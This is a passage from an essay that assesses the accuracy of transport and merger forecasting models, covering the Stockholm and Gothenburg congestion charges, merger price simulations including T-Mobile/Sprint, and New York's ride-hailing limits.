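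Drivers were much worse at predicting their own behaviour. Their answers to surveys in 2004, 2005 and 2006 implied a cut of 5–10% in private trips, but these trips fell by around 30%. Most people had not noticed the change even after making it. Eliasson suggests that this is because about two-thirds of the drivers crossing the cordon on any day cross it three days a week or less, and so have no fixed habit to compare with.

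Revenue was 14% below the forecast. If traffic falls by 20% instead of the forecast 16%, 80 of every 100 cars remain rather than 84, which lowers revenue by about 5%. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because planners underestimated how many vehicles would be exempt. Eliasson considers this error avoidable, since a simple traffic survey would have revealed it.

Eliasson and colleagues concluded that the model worked well enough to support the decision, and considerably better than experts' unaided judgment. One of them had led the design of the charge, so this is partly a self-assessment, as it was for the Nasdaq simulation. But they applied a sensible test, asking whether planners would have designed the charge differently, or dropped it, with a perfect forecast. Eliasson's answer is a qualified no, because the design was simple. A scheme with more checkpoints and finer price differences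 might have exposed the model's weaknesses.

### How much of the fall the charge caused

All these ratios treat the whole fall in traffic as an effect of the charge. Börjesson and colleagues estimated what traffic would have been without it, using a statistical model of traffic across the cordon since 1973 based on employment, fuel prices and car ownership. They estimated that the charge reduced traffic by 21.4% in 2006 and 22.3% in 2011, so the effect didn't wear off.

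Prud'homme and Kopp (2006), in *The Stockholm Toll*, put the fall in traffic caused by the charge much lower, at 14.6%. Traffic fell by 19.9% in the charged hours, but they subtracted the 5.3% fall in the hours when crossing was free, which they attributed to higher petrol prices. By their estimate, the model's forecast of 16% was slightly too high rather than too low.

The free hours are a poor control group, however. Eliasson points out that the charge also reduced traffic during those hours, because someone who leaves the car at home in the morning does not drive back in the evening. When the city switched the charge off in August 2006, traffic rose again but stayed 5–10% below its 2005 level. Börjesson and colleagues think that some drivers had formed new habits. The remaining fall could also mean that something else was reducing traffic, as Prud'homme and Kopp argued, but traffic was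 stable in the years before the trial, which makes the larger estimates more credible.

### What the model missed about travel times

The error in travel times was far larger. On roads crossing the cordon, predicted savings were close to measured ones, but on roads inside it the model underpredicted the cut in delays by 34%. Outside the cordon its predictions were, in Eliasson's words, "completely off". Queues had stretched back from the bottlenecks along the approach roads and shrank when the charge reduced traffic at the front, which a static model cannot represent.

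Engelson and van Amelsfort (2015) were more critical in *The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes*, although both were among the five researchers who had written the favourable comparison. They found that the model overestimated the effect on traffic and substantially underestimated the effect on travel times. It therefore considerably understated the economic benefits, which consist mostly of time savings. They report that making the delay curves steeper helped only marginally, because the fault lies in the static method itself.

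*Stockholm congestion charging* (Saifuzzaman, Engelson and colleagues, 2015) quotes figures from earlier research. For 7:30 to 9:00 in the morning, the Sampers model forecast 29% less traffic through the checkpoints and 5% shorter travel times on selected routes. Both actually fell by 13%, so the ratio of forecast to actual change was 2.2 for traffic and 0.4 for travel time.

A forecast of 29% is difficult to reconcile with the 17% that Eliasson reports for peak hours. The two comparisons cover different hours and probably also used different runs of the model. *The Gothenburg congestion charge* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2014) describes the Stockholm traffic forecast as slightly too high, which agrees with neither comparison. Anyone citing the accuracy of the Stockholm forecast should therefore say which run and which hours they mean.

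The errors of 29% and 5% are consistent with each other, because a model that underestimates the time saved also underestimates how many drivers return to the roads, and so overestimates the fall in traffic.

Stockholm's planners knew about this weakness. They made no official forecast of time savings and judged designs by the traffic at each bottleneck relative to its capacity. This was a good way to use a flawed model, which could be useful for design even though it was unfit for a cost-benefit analysis. Stockholm could manage without such an analysis because the trial let evaluators measure the time savings before residents voted. On the main approach roads, delays fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon.

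### Two dynamic models and two welfare results

A dynamic model simulates queues as they form and clear, and lets drivers change their departure time. Saifuzzaman and colleagues tested two such models on Stockholm. In SILVESTER, drivers choose between 15-minute departure slots and travel through a detailed street network with traffic signals. METROPOLIS simulates each driver separately in continuous time, and drivers adjust their plans from one day to the next, much as they do in an agent-based model.

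The researchers fitted both models to data from before the charge. Each model then reproduced about 95% of the variation in traffic across 59 roads, although METROPOLIS contained 19% more car trips than SILVESTER. The researchers then added the charge to both models, and the table shows the results for the morning.

| | SILVESTER | METROPOLIS | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic across the cordon | −25.3% | −12.4% | −18.1% |
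| Total time saved on 11 stretches of road | 4.3 min | 2.8 min | 7.8 min |
| Drivers' gain after paying the charge (million SEK) | 0.53 | −0.61 | – |
| Revenue (million SEK) | 0.91 | 1.27 | – |
| Net benefit (million SEK) | 1.44 | 0.66 | – |

Saifuzzaman and colleagues call the predictions satisfactory at the aggregate level. The two models gave similar average savings across all trips, at 6.8% and 7.6% of travel time, and reproduced traffic on the 59 roads well both before and after the charge. But one overstated the cut in traffic across the cordon by 40%, and the other understated it by 31%. Both also failed to predict much of the time saved on the measured roads. METROPOLIS did worse on this measure, and the researchers had run it without modelling queues that block the roads behind them.

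The estimates of welfare differ even more. In SILVESTER drivers as a group gain before the city spends any of the revenue, while in METROPOLIS they lose. The researchers suggest that this is because METROPOLIS gives everyone travelling for the same purpose the same value of time, while SILVESTER lets it vary. If a charge of 20 kronor saves six minutes, a driver who values an hour at 150 kronor gains 15 kronor of time and is 5 kronor worse off, but one who values it at 250 is 5 kronor better off. If the model gives every driver the average value of 150, they all lose 5 kronor.

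The standard textbook analysis has the same limitation. It assumes, among other things, identical drivers, unchanging congestion and perfectly predictable journeys (Fosgerau and Van Dender, 2010, *Road Pricing with Complications*). Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *Modeling Reliability Benefits* (2019) fitted several models of travel time variation to data from before the Stockholm charge and found that some, but not all, forecast the later variation well enough to use.

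Traffic counts cannot determine which welfare result is right, because nobody observes how much each driver values a saved minute. Both models fit the earlier traffic equally well and had similar errors in predicting the size of the traffic reduction, but one estimates more than twice the net benefit of the other. That benefit had to cover the cost of the charging system.

This is why a charge that clearly reduced traffic could still divide economists. Prud'homme and Kopp calculated that Stockholm's costs exceeded its benefits by more than a billion kronor a year, with time savings worth only about 110 million. They assumed that average speed on the approach roads falls in a straight line as traffic grows:

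speed = 60.1 − 0.0339 × thousands of trips

Removing 60,000 of 410,000 trips then raises the average speed from 46.2 to 48.2 km/h, which saves 22 seconds on a drive of 6.7 km. An average over the whole charged day probably hides most of the change at peak times, when queues were longest. But Prud'homme and Kopp also counted the cost of the charging system and of extra public transport, which would weigh against the scheme under any speed curve. *Efficiency of Congestion Charging* (Raux, Souche and Pons, 2012) describes a similar dispute over London.

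### Gothenburg and the value of time

Gothenburg introduced its charge in January 2013, mainly to help pay for a package of roads and railways. Its cordon was harder to design than the one in Stockholm, where water surrounds much of the centre and drivers had few ways around the checkpoints. Gothenburg's worst congestion was at a motorway junction outside the inner city, with free roads nearby. Planners needed 38 checkpoints, and drivers who crossed several within an hour paid only once.

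The forecast therefore depended on how many drivers would take a longer route to avoid paying. To estimate this, the modellers needed to know how the value of time, α, varied across drivers. A national survey had asked people to choose between hypothetical trips with different times and prices. For commuters it gave a mean of €11.30 an hour but a median of only €5.00, because a few people had very high values. With these values, the model predicted that most drivers with a free alternative route would take it. The modellers thought this implausible, partly because of what had happened in Stockholm.

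The modellers responded by stretching the distribution towards higher values. To decide how far, they asked 1,000 Gothenburg residents in 2010 to choose between routes connecting well-known landmarks, first without a charge and then with one. The answers implied a median value of time of €10.80 an hour, and the modellers moved the whole distribution up to match. They also assumed that drivers trade time against distance at 100 km per hour, so the cost per kilometre, β, rose from 5 cents to 10.8 cents.

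Suppose that the free route is 4 km and 8 minutes longer than the charged one, and that the charge is €1. Paying is worthwhile for a driver whose value of time is above

(charge − β × extra distance) / extra time

With the original figures, this is (1 − 0.20) / (8/60), or €6.00 an hour, and about 56% of commuters fall below it. With the stretched figures, it is €4.26 an hour, and about 23% fall below it. The adjustment, which is partly a matter of judgment, cuts the predicted share of detours by more than half.

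### What the forecast got right and wrong

Published figures for Gothenburg come from two versions of the forecast. Börjesson and Kristoffersson report the forecast made before the charge, while West and colleagues report a later version with updated roads, land use and delay curves.

| Traffic across the cordon | Forecast before the charge | Later version | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning peak | −18% | −11% | −12 to −13% |
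| Afternoon peak | −18% | −11% | −12% |
| Off-peak | −13% | −7% | −10 to −12% |

The measured figures vary slightly because the two papers define the periods differently. For all charged hours, the original forecast was a 15% fall and the actual fall was 12%, so the forecast was 1.25 times the actual fall. In the morning peak, it was about 1.4 times the actual fall.

The forecast was wrong partly because 45% of crossings were free under the one-hour rule, compared with about 30% implied by the model. Many people drove in and out again within the hour, which the model did not allow for. The average crossing therefore cost less than planners had assumed, and fewer drivers stayed away than forecast.

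West and colleagues corrected for this by lowering the charge in their version of the model to the average that drivers paid in 2013. Their peak-hour result is very close, but it relies on information from after the fact, as the rail forecast did once Train removed the walkers. It is good evidence that the model responds sensibly to the right charge, but it does not show that a planner in 2010 could have known what that charge would be.

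The model also predicted too many detours even with the higher time values. Of eight roads around the cordon, it overstated the morning increase on six. It forecast 18% more traffic on Angeredsbron, a bridge, where the measured increase was 4%, and 34% more on the Norrleden bypass, where the increase was 26%. On a seventh, Björlandavägen, traffic fell as the model predicted, but the planners had not believed the forecast and had prepared for an increase. On the eighth, another bridge, traffic rose 24% where the model predicted no change, partly because builders had just finished work on the motorway beside it.

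Travel time forecasts were more accurate for Gothenburg than for Stockholm. The later version predicted that the charge would shorten travel times by 14.0% on selected roads, and the measured cut was 14.6%. The average change was close even though two predicted travel times were off by 33%, one too low and one too high. Gothenburg had few of the long queues that the static model failed to capture in Stockholm.

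The forecast for first-year revenue was €93 million, 1.3 times the actual €71 million. The forecast, made in 2009, assumed that traffic would grow by 1.2% a year until the charge began, but it shrank by 0.7% a year as fuel prices rose and the economy weakened. This left about 9% less traffic to charge than expected. The extra free crossings removed roughly 21% of the remaining revenue, and the smaller response to the charge added back about 4%. Together these differences imply revenue of about €69 million, close to the actual figure. The error in traffic growth was in the counterfactual, so it would have occurred under any model of how drivers respond to a charge.

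### Carrying a correction from one city to another

The higher time values are a rare documented case of modellers using the errors of one forecast to improve the next. Börjesson and Kristoffersson raised them because, they explain, low values had been the main reason for overstating the fall in traffic in Stockholm. Drivers in Gothenburg took even fewer detours than the adjusted model predicted, so the correction was in the right direction, and the error would probably have been much larger without it.

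Still, Stockholm offered little evidence about this number, because few drivers there could choose between a charged road and a free one. The modellers learned from Stockholm that the survey values were too low, and from the route survey in Gothenburg by how much. It is also unclear why the correction was needed. In the Gothenburg survey, people tended to prefer large main roads even when these were slower, longer and charged. The high value of time may therefore reflect a preference for main roads, in which case the same correction could fail in a city where the free alternative is a motorway.

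A cruder correction, scaling up forecasts in proportion to the errors in Stockholm, would have made them less accurate. The model had forecast a 16% fall in traffic in Stockholm, and the actual fall was 20%. Scaling up the Gothenburg forecast by the same proportion would have raised it from 15% to 19%, when the actual fall was 12%. Scaling up the later version's time savings to correct for the 34% shortfall inside Stockholm's cordon would have turned a nearly exact 14.0% into 21%. The size and even the direction of the errors depended on local conditions, such as queues, water and payment rules.

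In both cities the model predicted a smaller response outside the peaks, when the charge was lower, but traffic fell by nearly the same percentage all day. The model seems to understate how readily people on shopping and leisure trips change their destination or go less often. In Gothenburg's original forecast, a general overstatement of the traffic cut happened to cancel this error, which became visible when West and colleagues corrected the average charge.

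Eliasson and colleagues had drawn a more general lesson from Stockholm: if a model forecasts that a charge will reduce congestion, it most likely will. Gothenburg's results support that lesson, but they give less support to using one city's numbers to forecast another's. Even within one city, the response to a charge can change over time. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review of the first ten years, found that drivers in both cities responded less when the charges went up than when they were introduced. A planner who forecast the effect of the increases from the original response would have predicted too large a cut in traffic and too little revenue.

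## Merger simulations checked against prices, 2000 to 2026

Evaluators could check only a few congestion forecasts from the three cities, but mergers between competitors offer many more forecasts. Economists predict how much prices will rise with much the same equilibrium model each time, and sales data later show the actual prices. In July 2026 a team of economists compared forecasts with outcomes for 101 mergers, probably the largest set of equilibrium forecasts by one method that anyone has checked. All 101 mergers involved packaged consumer goods, but economists applied the same reasoning when T-Mobile bought Sprint.

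Competition authorities need to forecast a merger's effects because breaking up a completed merger is extremely costly. According to *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2008), the two US antitrust agencies conducted about 75 major merger investigations a year.

### How a merger simulation works

A firm that raises its price by a dollar earns a dollar more on each unit it still sells, and loses its profit margin on each unit it no longer sells. At the most profitable price, the two effects balance. For a firm with one product, this gives

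(p − c) / p = 1 / e

where p is the price, c is the cost of making one more unit, and e is the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Analysts can see p and estimate e from past prices and sales, so the formula reveals c, which firms keep secret. If a product sells for $10 and e is 2.5, the margin is 40% and the cost is $6.

The simulation then changes which firm owns each product. Suppose products A and B each sell 100 units at $10 and cost $6 to make. Each $1 increase in A's price loses 25 sales of A, and 10 of those customers buy B instead. If different firms own A and B, A's owner gains $100 from the increase and loses 25 × $4 = $100, so it has no reason to change the price. After a merger, the same owner also earns 10 × $4 = $40 on B, so raising A's price is profitable. Economists call this incentive upward pricing pressure. They often express it per lost sale. Here, 40% of the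 lost customers switch to B, which earns $4 per unit, so the pressure is 40% of $4, or $1.60.

To turn this incentive into a forecast, analysts solve the pricing condition for all products at once, including those of rivals. The forecast depends on how customers would react to prices that nobody has charged yet. If a $1 rise always cuts a product's own sales by 25 units and adds 10 units to the other's, the merged firm charges $11.33 for both products, a rise of 13%. If instead a 1% rise always cuts a product's own sales by 2.5% and adds 1% to the other's, the most profitable common price is $18, a rise of 80%. Both demand curves fit the pre-merger data equally well.

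With either curve, the cost of each product would have to fall from $6 to $3.33 for the merger not to raise prices. The figure is the same because it depends only on reactions at today's price. A regulator can therefore ask whether a 44% cost saving is believable without knowing which curve is right.

### Airlines, motor oil and syrup

Early tests gave mixed results. In 2000 Aviv Nevo simulated mergers between breakfast cereal makers, and the results were close to the actual price changes for the two mergers in the data. Craig Peters (2006) tested simulations more formally on five US airline mergers of the 1980s. According to Weinberg and Hosken, who count six mergers, the simulated price changes differed from the actual ones by an average of 11 percentage points with a nested logit model of demand and 9 points with a more flexible one. Most errors were underestimates. Peters attributed much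 of the gap to changes in airlines' costs or in how they competed, which the simulation holds fixed.

Weinberg and Hosken studied two mergers that had looked risky beforehand. They estimated three kinds of demand curve using only data from before each merger, simulated the new prices, and compared them with what shops charged afterwards. *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg 2011) later did the same for Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands.

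| Merger | Simulated price rise | Measured price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pennzoil and Quaker State (motor oil) | Usually under 5% | 4–8% |
| Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth's (syrup) | Usually 5–20% | None |
| Procter & Gamble and Tambrands | About 1% | At least 5% |

The simulation predicted more harm from the syrup merger than from the motor oil merger, but the reverse was true. An agency with the staff to challenge only one of them would have chosen syrup, where customers were not harmed. Weinberg and Hosken found that shifts in demand after the mergers explained little of the error. Costs would have had to change by more than 15% to reconcile the predicted and actual prices, which is implausible for bottling oil or syrup. That leaves the model's assumptions about demand or about how firms compete, and the data were not enough to determine which were wrong.

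Like the NAFTA reruns, none of these were ex ante forecasts.

### A forecast made before the merger

A Swedish case comes closer to a strict test. In December 2008, GlaxoSmithKline notified the Swedish Competition Authority that it planned to buy AstraZeneca Tika. The two were the only sellers of paracetamol in Sweden, where it made up 42% of over-the-counter painkiller sales. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven compare the simulation they built for the authority during the investigation with two years of later prices.

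They used monthly sales from 1995 to 2008 and a nested logit model that groups painkillers by form (ordinary or fizzy tablets) and active substance. Each customer buys a single unit in one version of the model and spends a fixed budget in the other, so that customers in the second version don't become much more sensitive to price as it rises. They simulated both versions with firms that set prices independently and with firms that partly took each other's profits into account.

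| Forecast rise in paracetamol prices | No cost saving | 25% cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, independent pricing | 34% | 5% |
| Fixed budget, partial coordination | 28% | 0% |
| Single unit, independent pricing | 13% | 2% |
| Single unit, partial coordination | 16% | 9% |

Björnerstedt and Verboven preferred the fixed-budget version, partly because the costs it implied under independent pricing were broadly in line with the figures the companies had supplied. It gave an average margin of 49%, while the single-unit version gave 16%. This check is useful because analysts can make it before anyone knows the outcome.

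The authority cleared the merger in April 2009. It wrote that the study showed no significant price increases, which was true only if the merger produced large cost savings. It also expected new competitors to enter once the state pharmacy monopoly ended, which probably mattered more.

Paracetamol prices jumped within a month of the merger. Over the next two years they averaged 42% more than in the two years before, while other painkillers rose by about 5%, so paracetamol rose 35% relative to rivals. The preferred forecast of 34% has a forecast ratio of 0.81 against the total rise and 0.97 against the relative rise. If the authority had relied on the single-unit version, those ratios would have been about 0.3 and 0.4.

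A change in pack sizes complicates the measured effect. The medicines regulator had asked manufacturers to sell smaller packs, and the merged firm cut one of its best-selling packs from 30 tablets to 20 while lowering the price only from 41.5 kronor to 38.5. That raised the price per tablet by 39%. The company blamed the cost of the smaller packs, but other firms also shrank theirs without a comparable price increase.

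The model forecast the average price rise more accurately than the details. It predicted that GSK, the smaller seller, would raise prices by 60% and AZT by 21%, but the actual rises were 46% and 43%. It predicted a rise of less than 1% for aspirin-type painkillers, which went up by 11%. It also predicted that paracetamol's market share would fall by 7.1 percentage points, but it fell by only 3.3. Björnerstedt and Verboven suggest that the forecast for the two firms was wrong because, in this kind of model, a merged company sets the same markup on all its products, which real companies need not do.

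This evaluation is a self-assessment, like those of the Nasdaq model and the Stockholm charge. It also concerns an extreme merger, which created a monopoly in the largest segment of the market. Most mergers that regulators judge are much less clear-cut.

### Overpredicted size, better ranking

Researchers usually study mergers that look interesting, so their results are hard to generalise. *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, for example, covers five consumer goods mergers chosen because they seemed the most problematic, and four of them raised prices. To avoid this, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, studied every deal over $280 million between 2006 and 2017 in which makers of packaged goods competed in at least one product. The revised version estimates an average price effect between −0.6% and 1.0%, with a standard deviation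 of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points.

In July 2026 the same three economists and two others compared simulated with actual price changes for 101 mergers in this industry (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*). The simulations typically predicted larger changes than occurred. But they were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than rules based on market concentration or shortcuts that approximate the price effect without a full simulation.

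Some overprediction is built into the method. A simulation that changes only who owns competing products and holds costs fixed always forecasts a price rise. Effects in the earlier study averaged near zero and varied widely, so prices must have fallen after many of the mergers, and no simulation of that kind could have predicted those falls.

Forecasts can also look too high because they can be checked only against mergers that went ahead. Suppose a model forecasts a 10% price rise for each of ten mergers, of which five would raise prices by 15% and five by 5%. If regulators use the companies' documents to identify and block three of the 15% mergers, the remaining seven raise prices by 7.9% on average. The ratio of the forecast to the actual average rise is then 1.27, although the model was right on average across all ten.

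*Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) tested forecasts for the merger of American Airlines and US Airways. The standard simulation predicted an average fare increase of 6.66%, but the median prediction was 1.45%. Forecasts of up to 40% on a few routes, where the merger left something close to a monopoly, pulled up the average. A machine-learning model that did not assume a particular form of competition predicted an average increase of 2.16%, and its typical error was less than half that of the standard simulation.

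A model can be badly wrong about the size of price rises and still rank mergers correctly. Suppose it predicts rises of 20%, 10% and 5% for three mergers, and the true figures are 8%, 4% and 2%. Every forecast is 2.5 times too high, but an agency that can challenge only one merger will still pick the right one. An agency that challenges every merger with a forecast rise above 5% will challenge two, one of them unnecessarily. If it knew the size of the error, it could raise its threshold to 12.5% and challenge only the first. According to the revised retrospective, the consumer goods mergers that US agencies challenged suggest that they use a threshold of a 4.8–6.3% expected price rise. Changing the threshold cannot correct forecasts that rank mergers in the wrong order, as happened with syrup and motor oil.

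The rules that the simulations outperformed use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the merging firms' shares. Nocke and Whinston (2022) argue that regulators screening mergers for price rises should look only at this change, not at the level of the index.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is quick to calculate, but it treats all the products in a market as equally close substitutes. GSK and AZT had 10.6% and 31.5% of Swedish painkiller sales, so their merger raised the index by 2 × 10.6 × 31.5 = 668 points. A merger between two firms with the same shares, one selling only paracetamol and the other only ibuprofen, would have raised it by the same amount but given them much less power to raise prices. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating paracetamol as a separate market,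 but then the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Simulations use estimates, based on sales, of how readily customers switch between products, which is probably why they rank mergers better.

### Rival forecasts for T-Mobile and Sprint

In 2018 T-Mobile, the third-largest US mobile carrier, agreed to buy Sprint, the fourth-largest. The deal needed approval from the FCC and the Justice Department, and both received conflicting economic evidence. At the FCC, DISH, which opposed the deal at the time, filed a simulation that forecast higher prices. Economists working for T-Mobile and Sprint filed one that forecast gains for customers, because the combined network would be faster and cheaper to run.

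The FCC accepted part of each argument. Dua and Waehrer, economists who worked on the case, report in *Three Things You Might Not Have Known About the Sprint/T-Mobile Merger Litigation* (2021) that the FCC's "static" analysis found that unconditional approval would have put upward pressure on prices, but the agency expected better quality and stronger competition over time to offset it. The Justice Department was more pessimistic and required a remedy in which DISH would buy Sprint's prepaid brand, Boost, use T-Mobile's network for seven years and build a fourth national network of its own.

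Thirteen states and the District of Columbia still sued to block the merger, and the case went to trial in New York in December 2019. Their economist, Carl Shapiro, calculated that the merger would raise the HHI by 679 points, according to their closing brief (Plaintiff States, 2020). That is almost the same as for the Swedish painkillers. The defence economist, Michael Katz, counted companies that resell network access as separate competitors and measured shares by revenue, but his figures still showed a rise of 313 points to 2,611. Under the guidelines of the time, a rise of more than 200 points to a level above 2,500 was presumed harmful.

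Shapiro also estimated that about 40% of customers who left T-Mobile went to Sprint, and about 50% of those who left Sprint went to T-Mobile. Trial evidence put T-Mobile's margin at about 50%. If Sprint had earned the same margin on similar prices, the pricing pressure on T-Mobile would have been 40% of 50%, or 20% of the price, before accounting for any cost savings or the sale of Boost. Law360 reported that the judge heard an estimate of $4–8 billion in harm to consumers.

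The defence relied on cost savings estimated with a model of the companies' networks. Dua and Waehrer point out that much of the saving came from the model's prediction that each company's costs would rise steeply if it stayed independent, although there had been no sign of this before. The predicted rise depended on customers demanding much faster service. The FCC had called estimating the savings "a difficult and inherently uncertain task".

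### How the judge treated the models

In February 2020 Judge Victor Marrero ruled for the companies. He wrote that the experts' "incompatible visions of the competitive future" "essentially cancel each other out". According to the law firm Weil (2020), he gave more credit to executives' testimony than to economic models and did not believe the merged company would compete less hard. A critical ProMarket essay quotes his view that the future is "not necessarily guided by theoretical forces or mathematical models".

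The judge did accept some of the economic evidence. National Law Review's *T-Mobile-Sprint Proposed Efficiencies Overcome Historical Litigation Precedent* reports that the judge found "substantial merit" in the claimed efficiencies, which rested largely on the network model. Compass Lexecon, Katz's consulting firm, says the decision cited his testimony favourably many times.

Although the two forecasts conflicted, the court could have tested them by comparing each side's assumptions with existing data, as Björnerstedt and Verboven did with the painkiller margins. The states urged the judge to distrust the network model on similar grounds, arguing that its estimates were impossible to verify and that the companies had not produced them in the ordinary course of business. Knowing how forecasts of either kind had performed in earlier mobile mergers would also have helped. *Competitive Effects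 of T-Mobile/Sprint* lists four European Union mergers, in Austria, Ireland, Germany and Italy, that reduced the number of networks from four to three between 2012 and 2016.

### What happened to prices and competition

Economists still disagree about whether the merger helped or harmed consumers. Crandall and Hazlett (2025) examined prices, investment, service quality, market shares and profits after the merger and concluded that the data are consistent with gains for consumers. According to Total Telecom, the consultancy Rewheel reached the opposite conclusion. Rewheel found that US prices had been falling before the merger, as they were elsewhere, but afterwards either stopped falling or fell much more slowly. Customers have also sued over what they say were higher prices.

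Neither study can compare affected American customers with unaffected ones, because the three remaining carriers serve the whole country and react to each other. Rewheel's comparison with other countries assumes that, without the merger, American prices would have kept following theirs through the pandemic, the inflation after it and the building of 5G networks. Some of the improvements that Crandall and Hazlett list might have come from those networks without the merger. A customer who pays the same for much faster service is also better off, but the two sides can value that speed differently. These problems make it impossible to calculate a forecast ratio for prices. Nobody can ever directly check the defence's most important forecast, of what Sprint and T-Mobile would each have spent on their own, because they no longer exist as separate companies.

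The forecast about DISH is easier to judge. A year after the ruling, ProMarket (2021) called the remedy ill-designed and asked why regulators who wanted four competitors had let one of the existing four disappear. Crandall and Hazlett, who otherwise defend the merger, found no plausible benefit to competition from the new network. In August 2025 DISH's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to rely mainly on AT&T's network to serve its customers.

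## New York's limits on ride-hailing cars, 2015 to 2020

Less than two months before Judge Marrero set aside the economists' models in the T-Mobile case, another judge in New York annulled a limit on the time that drivers for Uber, Lyft and similar services could spend without a passenger in central Manhattan. The judge did so partly because of how the city had used a model to justify the limit. The city had earlier proposed and dropped a cap on the number of cars, then paused new licences. It is hard to judge the accuracy of the forecasts for these policies, because the courts stopped one policy before it took effect and the pandemic cut short the test of another.

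### How cars, waits and traffic depend on each other

A ride-hailing driver spends time with a passenger (T), driving to the next passenger (E) and idle until the next request (I). If passengers take Q rides an hour, the number of cars on the road is

N = Q × (T + E + I)

with the times in hours. New York counts both E and I as cruising, so

cruising share = (E + I) / (T + E + I)

The passenger's wait is roughly E, and it depends on how many idle cars are nearby. That number is Q × I. If it quadruples, the typical distance to the nearest idle car halves, which gives

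E = k / √(Q × I)

Both k and T rise when traffic slows, and both depend on N because ride-hailing cars add to traffic. Q falls when fares or waits rise. In equilibrium all these relationships hold at once, so a regulator who changes N also changes waits, idle time and speeds.

In 2018 the average ride in the Manhattan core, the area south of 96th Street, took 20 minutes. Before each ride, the driver spent about 8.3 minutes idle and 5.6 minutes reaching the passenger, so cruising, which includes both, took up 41% of the 33.9-minute total. At 10,000 rides an hour, that requires 5,650 cars, of which about 1,380 are idle. If the city removes 5% of the cars, and demand and street speeds stay the same, the equations give a drop in idle time from 8.3 to 5.0 minutes and a 29% increase in passengers' waits, from 5.6 to 7.2 minutes.

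Cars can only get so busy, because with fewer idle cars each driver travels further to the next passenger, which uses up the time saved. In this example, cruising can't fall below 12.1 minutes a ride, or 38% of driving time, unless the number of rides changes. Real companies can get below that minimum by assigning a driver the next passenger before the current ride ends, or by getting passengers to share rides.

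### The cap that the city dropped in 2015

In June 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration asked the City Council to limit the growth of large car services to 1% for up to a year, while it studied their effect on traffic. According to Streetsblog New York City's *Team de Blasio Makes Its Case for a One-Year "Uber Cap"* (2015), officials told the council that traffic in Manhattan's business district was 9% slower in 2014 than in 2010, although 6% fewer vehicles entered it each day. The number of for-hire vehicles, the city's term for car services other than yellow taxis, had grown by 63% since 2011. Officials inferred from these trends that for-hire vehicles were circulating inside the district and slowing traffic, but they had no estimate of how much a cap would speed it up.

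Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that displayed the waits it projected under the cap (Lorenzetti, *Uber faces off with New York mayor*, 2015). The Manhattan Institute reported that the option showed either a 25-minute wait or no cars. Uber said its bases were growing by about 3% a month, so after a year the cap would have left it with about 29% fewer cars than otherwise. Waits would probably have risen if demand had kept pace, but the display was a campaign tool and gave users no way to check the 25-minute figure.

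De Blasio dropped the cap that July in return for a four-month study, as Mays (2015) reported in *De Blasio Drops Plan to Cap Uber's Growth, For Now*. The resulting *For-Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* (2016), from the New York City Mayor's Office, cost $2 million. It attributed slower traffic mainly to freight, construction and population growth. App rides in the business district had mostly replaced taxi rides, so the total distance driven there had barely changed between 2014 and 2015. The study recommended no cap.

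This conclusion was weaker than it looked. The study took its figures for private cars and trucks from a regional travel model with values for 2010 and 2020. The analysts drew a straight line between the two, so they could not have detected a sudden change in car or truck traffic in 2015. They also measured distance, which leaves out the time empty cars spend double-parked, so the city's next study counted hours instead.

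The 2016 study also forecast that, if only the for-hire market changed, congestion in 2020 would be comparable to 2015, with modest extra delay if app rides drew people away from public transport. By March 2019, the large app companies were providing nearly 770,000 rides a day, up from 60,000 in January 2015, and the city reported that congestion had steadily worsened. Conditions outside the for-hire market had also changed, so this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, but a regulator could learn little from a forecast that assumed they would stay the same.

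### A pause first, a forecast afterwards

In August 2018 the council stopped new for-hire licences for 12 months, except for wheelchair-accessible cars and some drivers who were already buying a car through a lease. Local Law 147 of 2018 required the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), which licenses the cars, and the Department of Transportation to study the industry during those 12 months, so the pause began before the city had a model of its effects.

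Uber predicted that a cap would not reduce congestion and would probably bring longer waits, higher prices and much less reliable service outside Manhattan. It pointed to yellow taxis, whose number the city had long capped. They could pick up passengers anywhere, but 92% of their rides began in Manhattan. Lyft predicted a return to "an era of struggling to get a ride", particularly in the outer boroughs, according to The Express Tribune. Instead of a cap, Uber wanted a charge on all vehicles, which New York introduced in 2025.

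The city's model, published ten months later, supported much of Uber's argument. It forecast that holding the fleet at its August 2018 size would cut evening-peak ride-hailing hours in the core by only 4% and raise wait times outside the core by 15%.

### The model behind the cruising limit

The agencies published the model's results in June 2019 in *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York's For-Hire Vehicle Sector*. HDR, a consultancy that had also worked on the 2016 study, led the team. The model divided the city into 24 areas and solved for supply and demand on every route between them in four periods of the week.

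The team projected trip records from June 2018 forward to 2020, assuming that demand would grow by about 1% in the core and 50% elsewhere. The projection included the ride surcharge and the driver pay floor that began in February 2019. To simulate a limit on cruising, the model first lowered fares to attract more passengers. If the companies' commission halved before cruising fell to the limit, the model then moved drivers out of the core and spread them across the rest of the city. It calculated waits from the share of time that drivers had passengers, using a single elasticity.

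| Policy (evening peak, compared with no action in 2020) | Ride-hailing hours in the core | Waits in the core | Waits elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit cruising in the core to 31% | −21% | +11% | −3% |
| Hold licences at August 2018 level | −4% | +3% | +15% |
| Minimum fare equal to taxi fare | −1% | −1% | 0% |
| Cruising limit and minimum fare | −25% | +11% | −4% |
| Cruising limit and licence limit | −24% | +13% | +9% |

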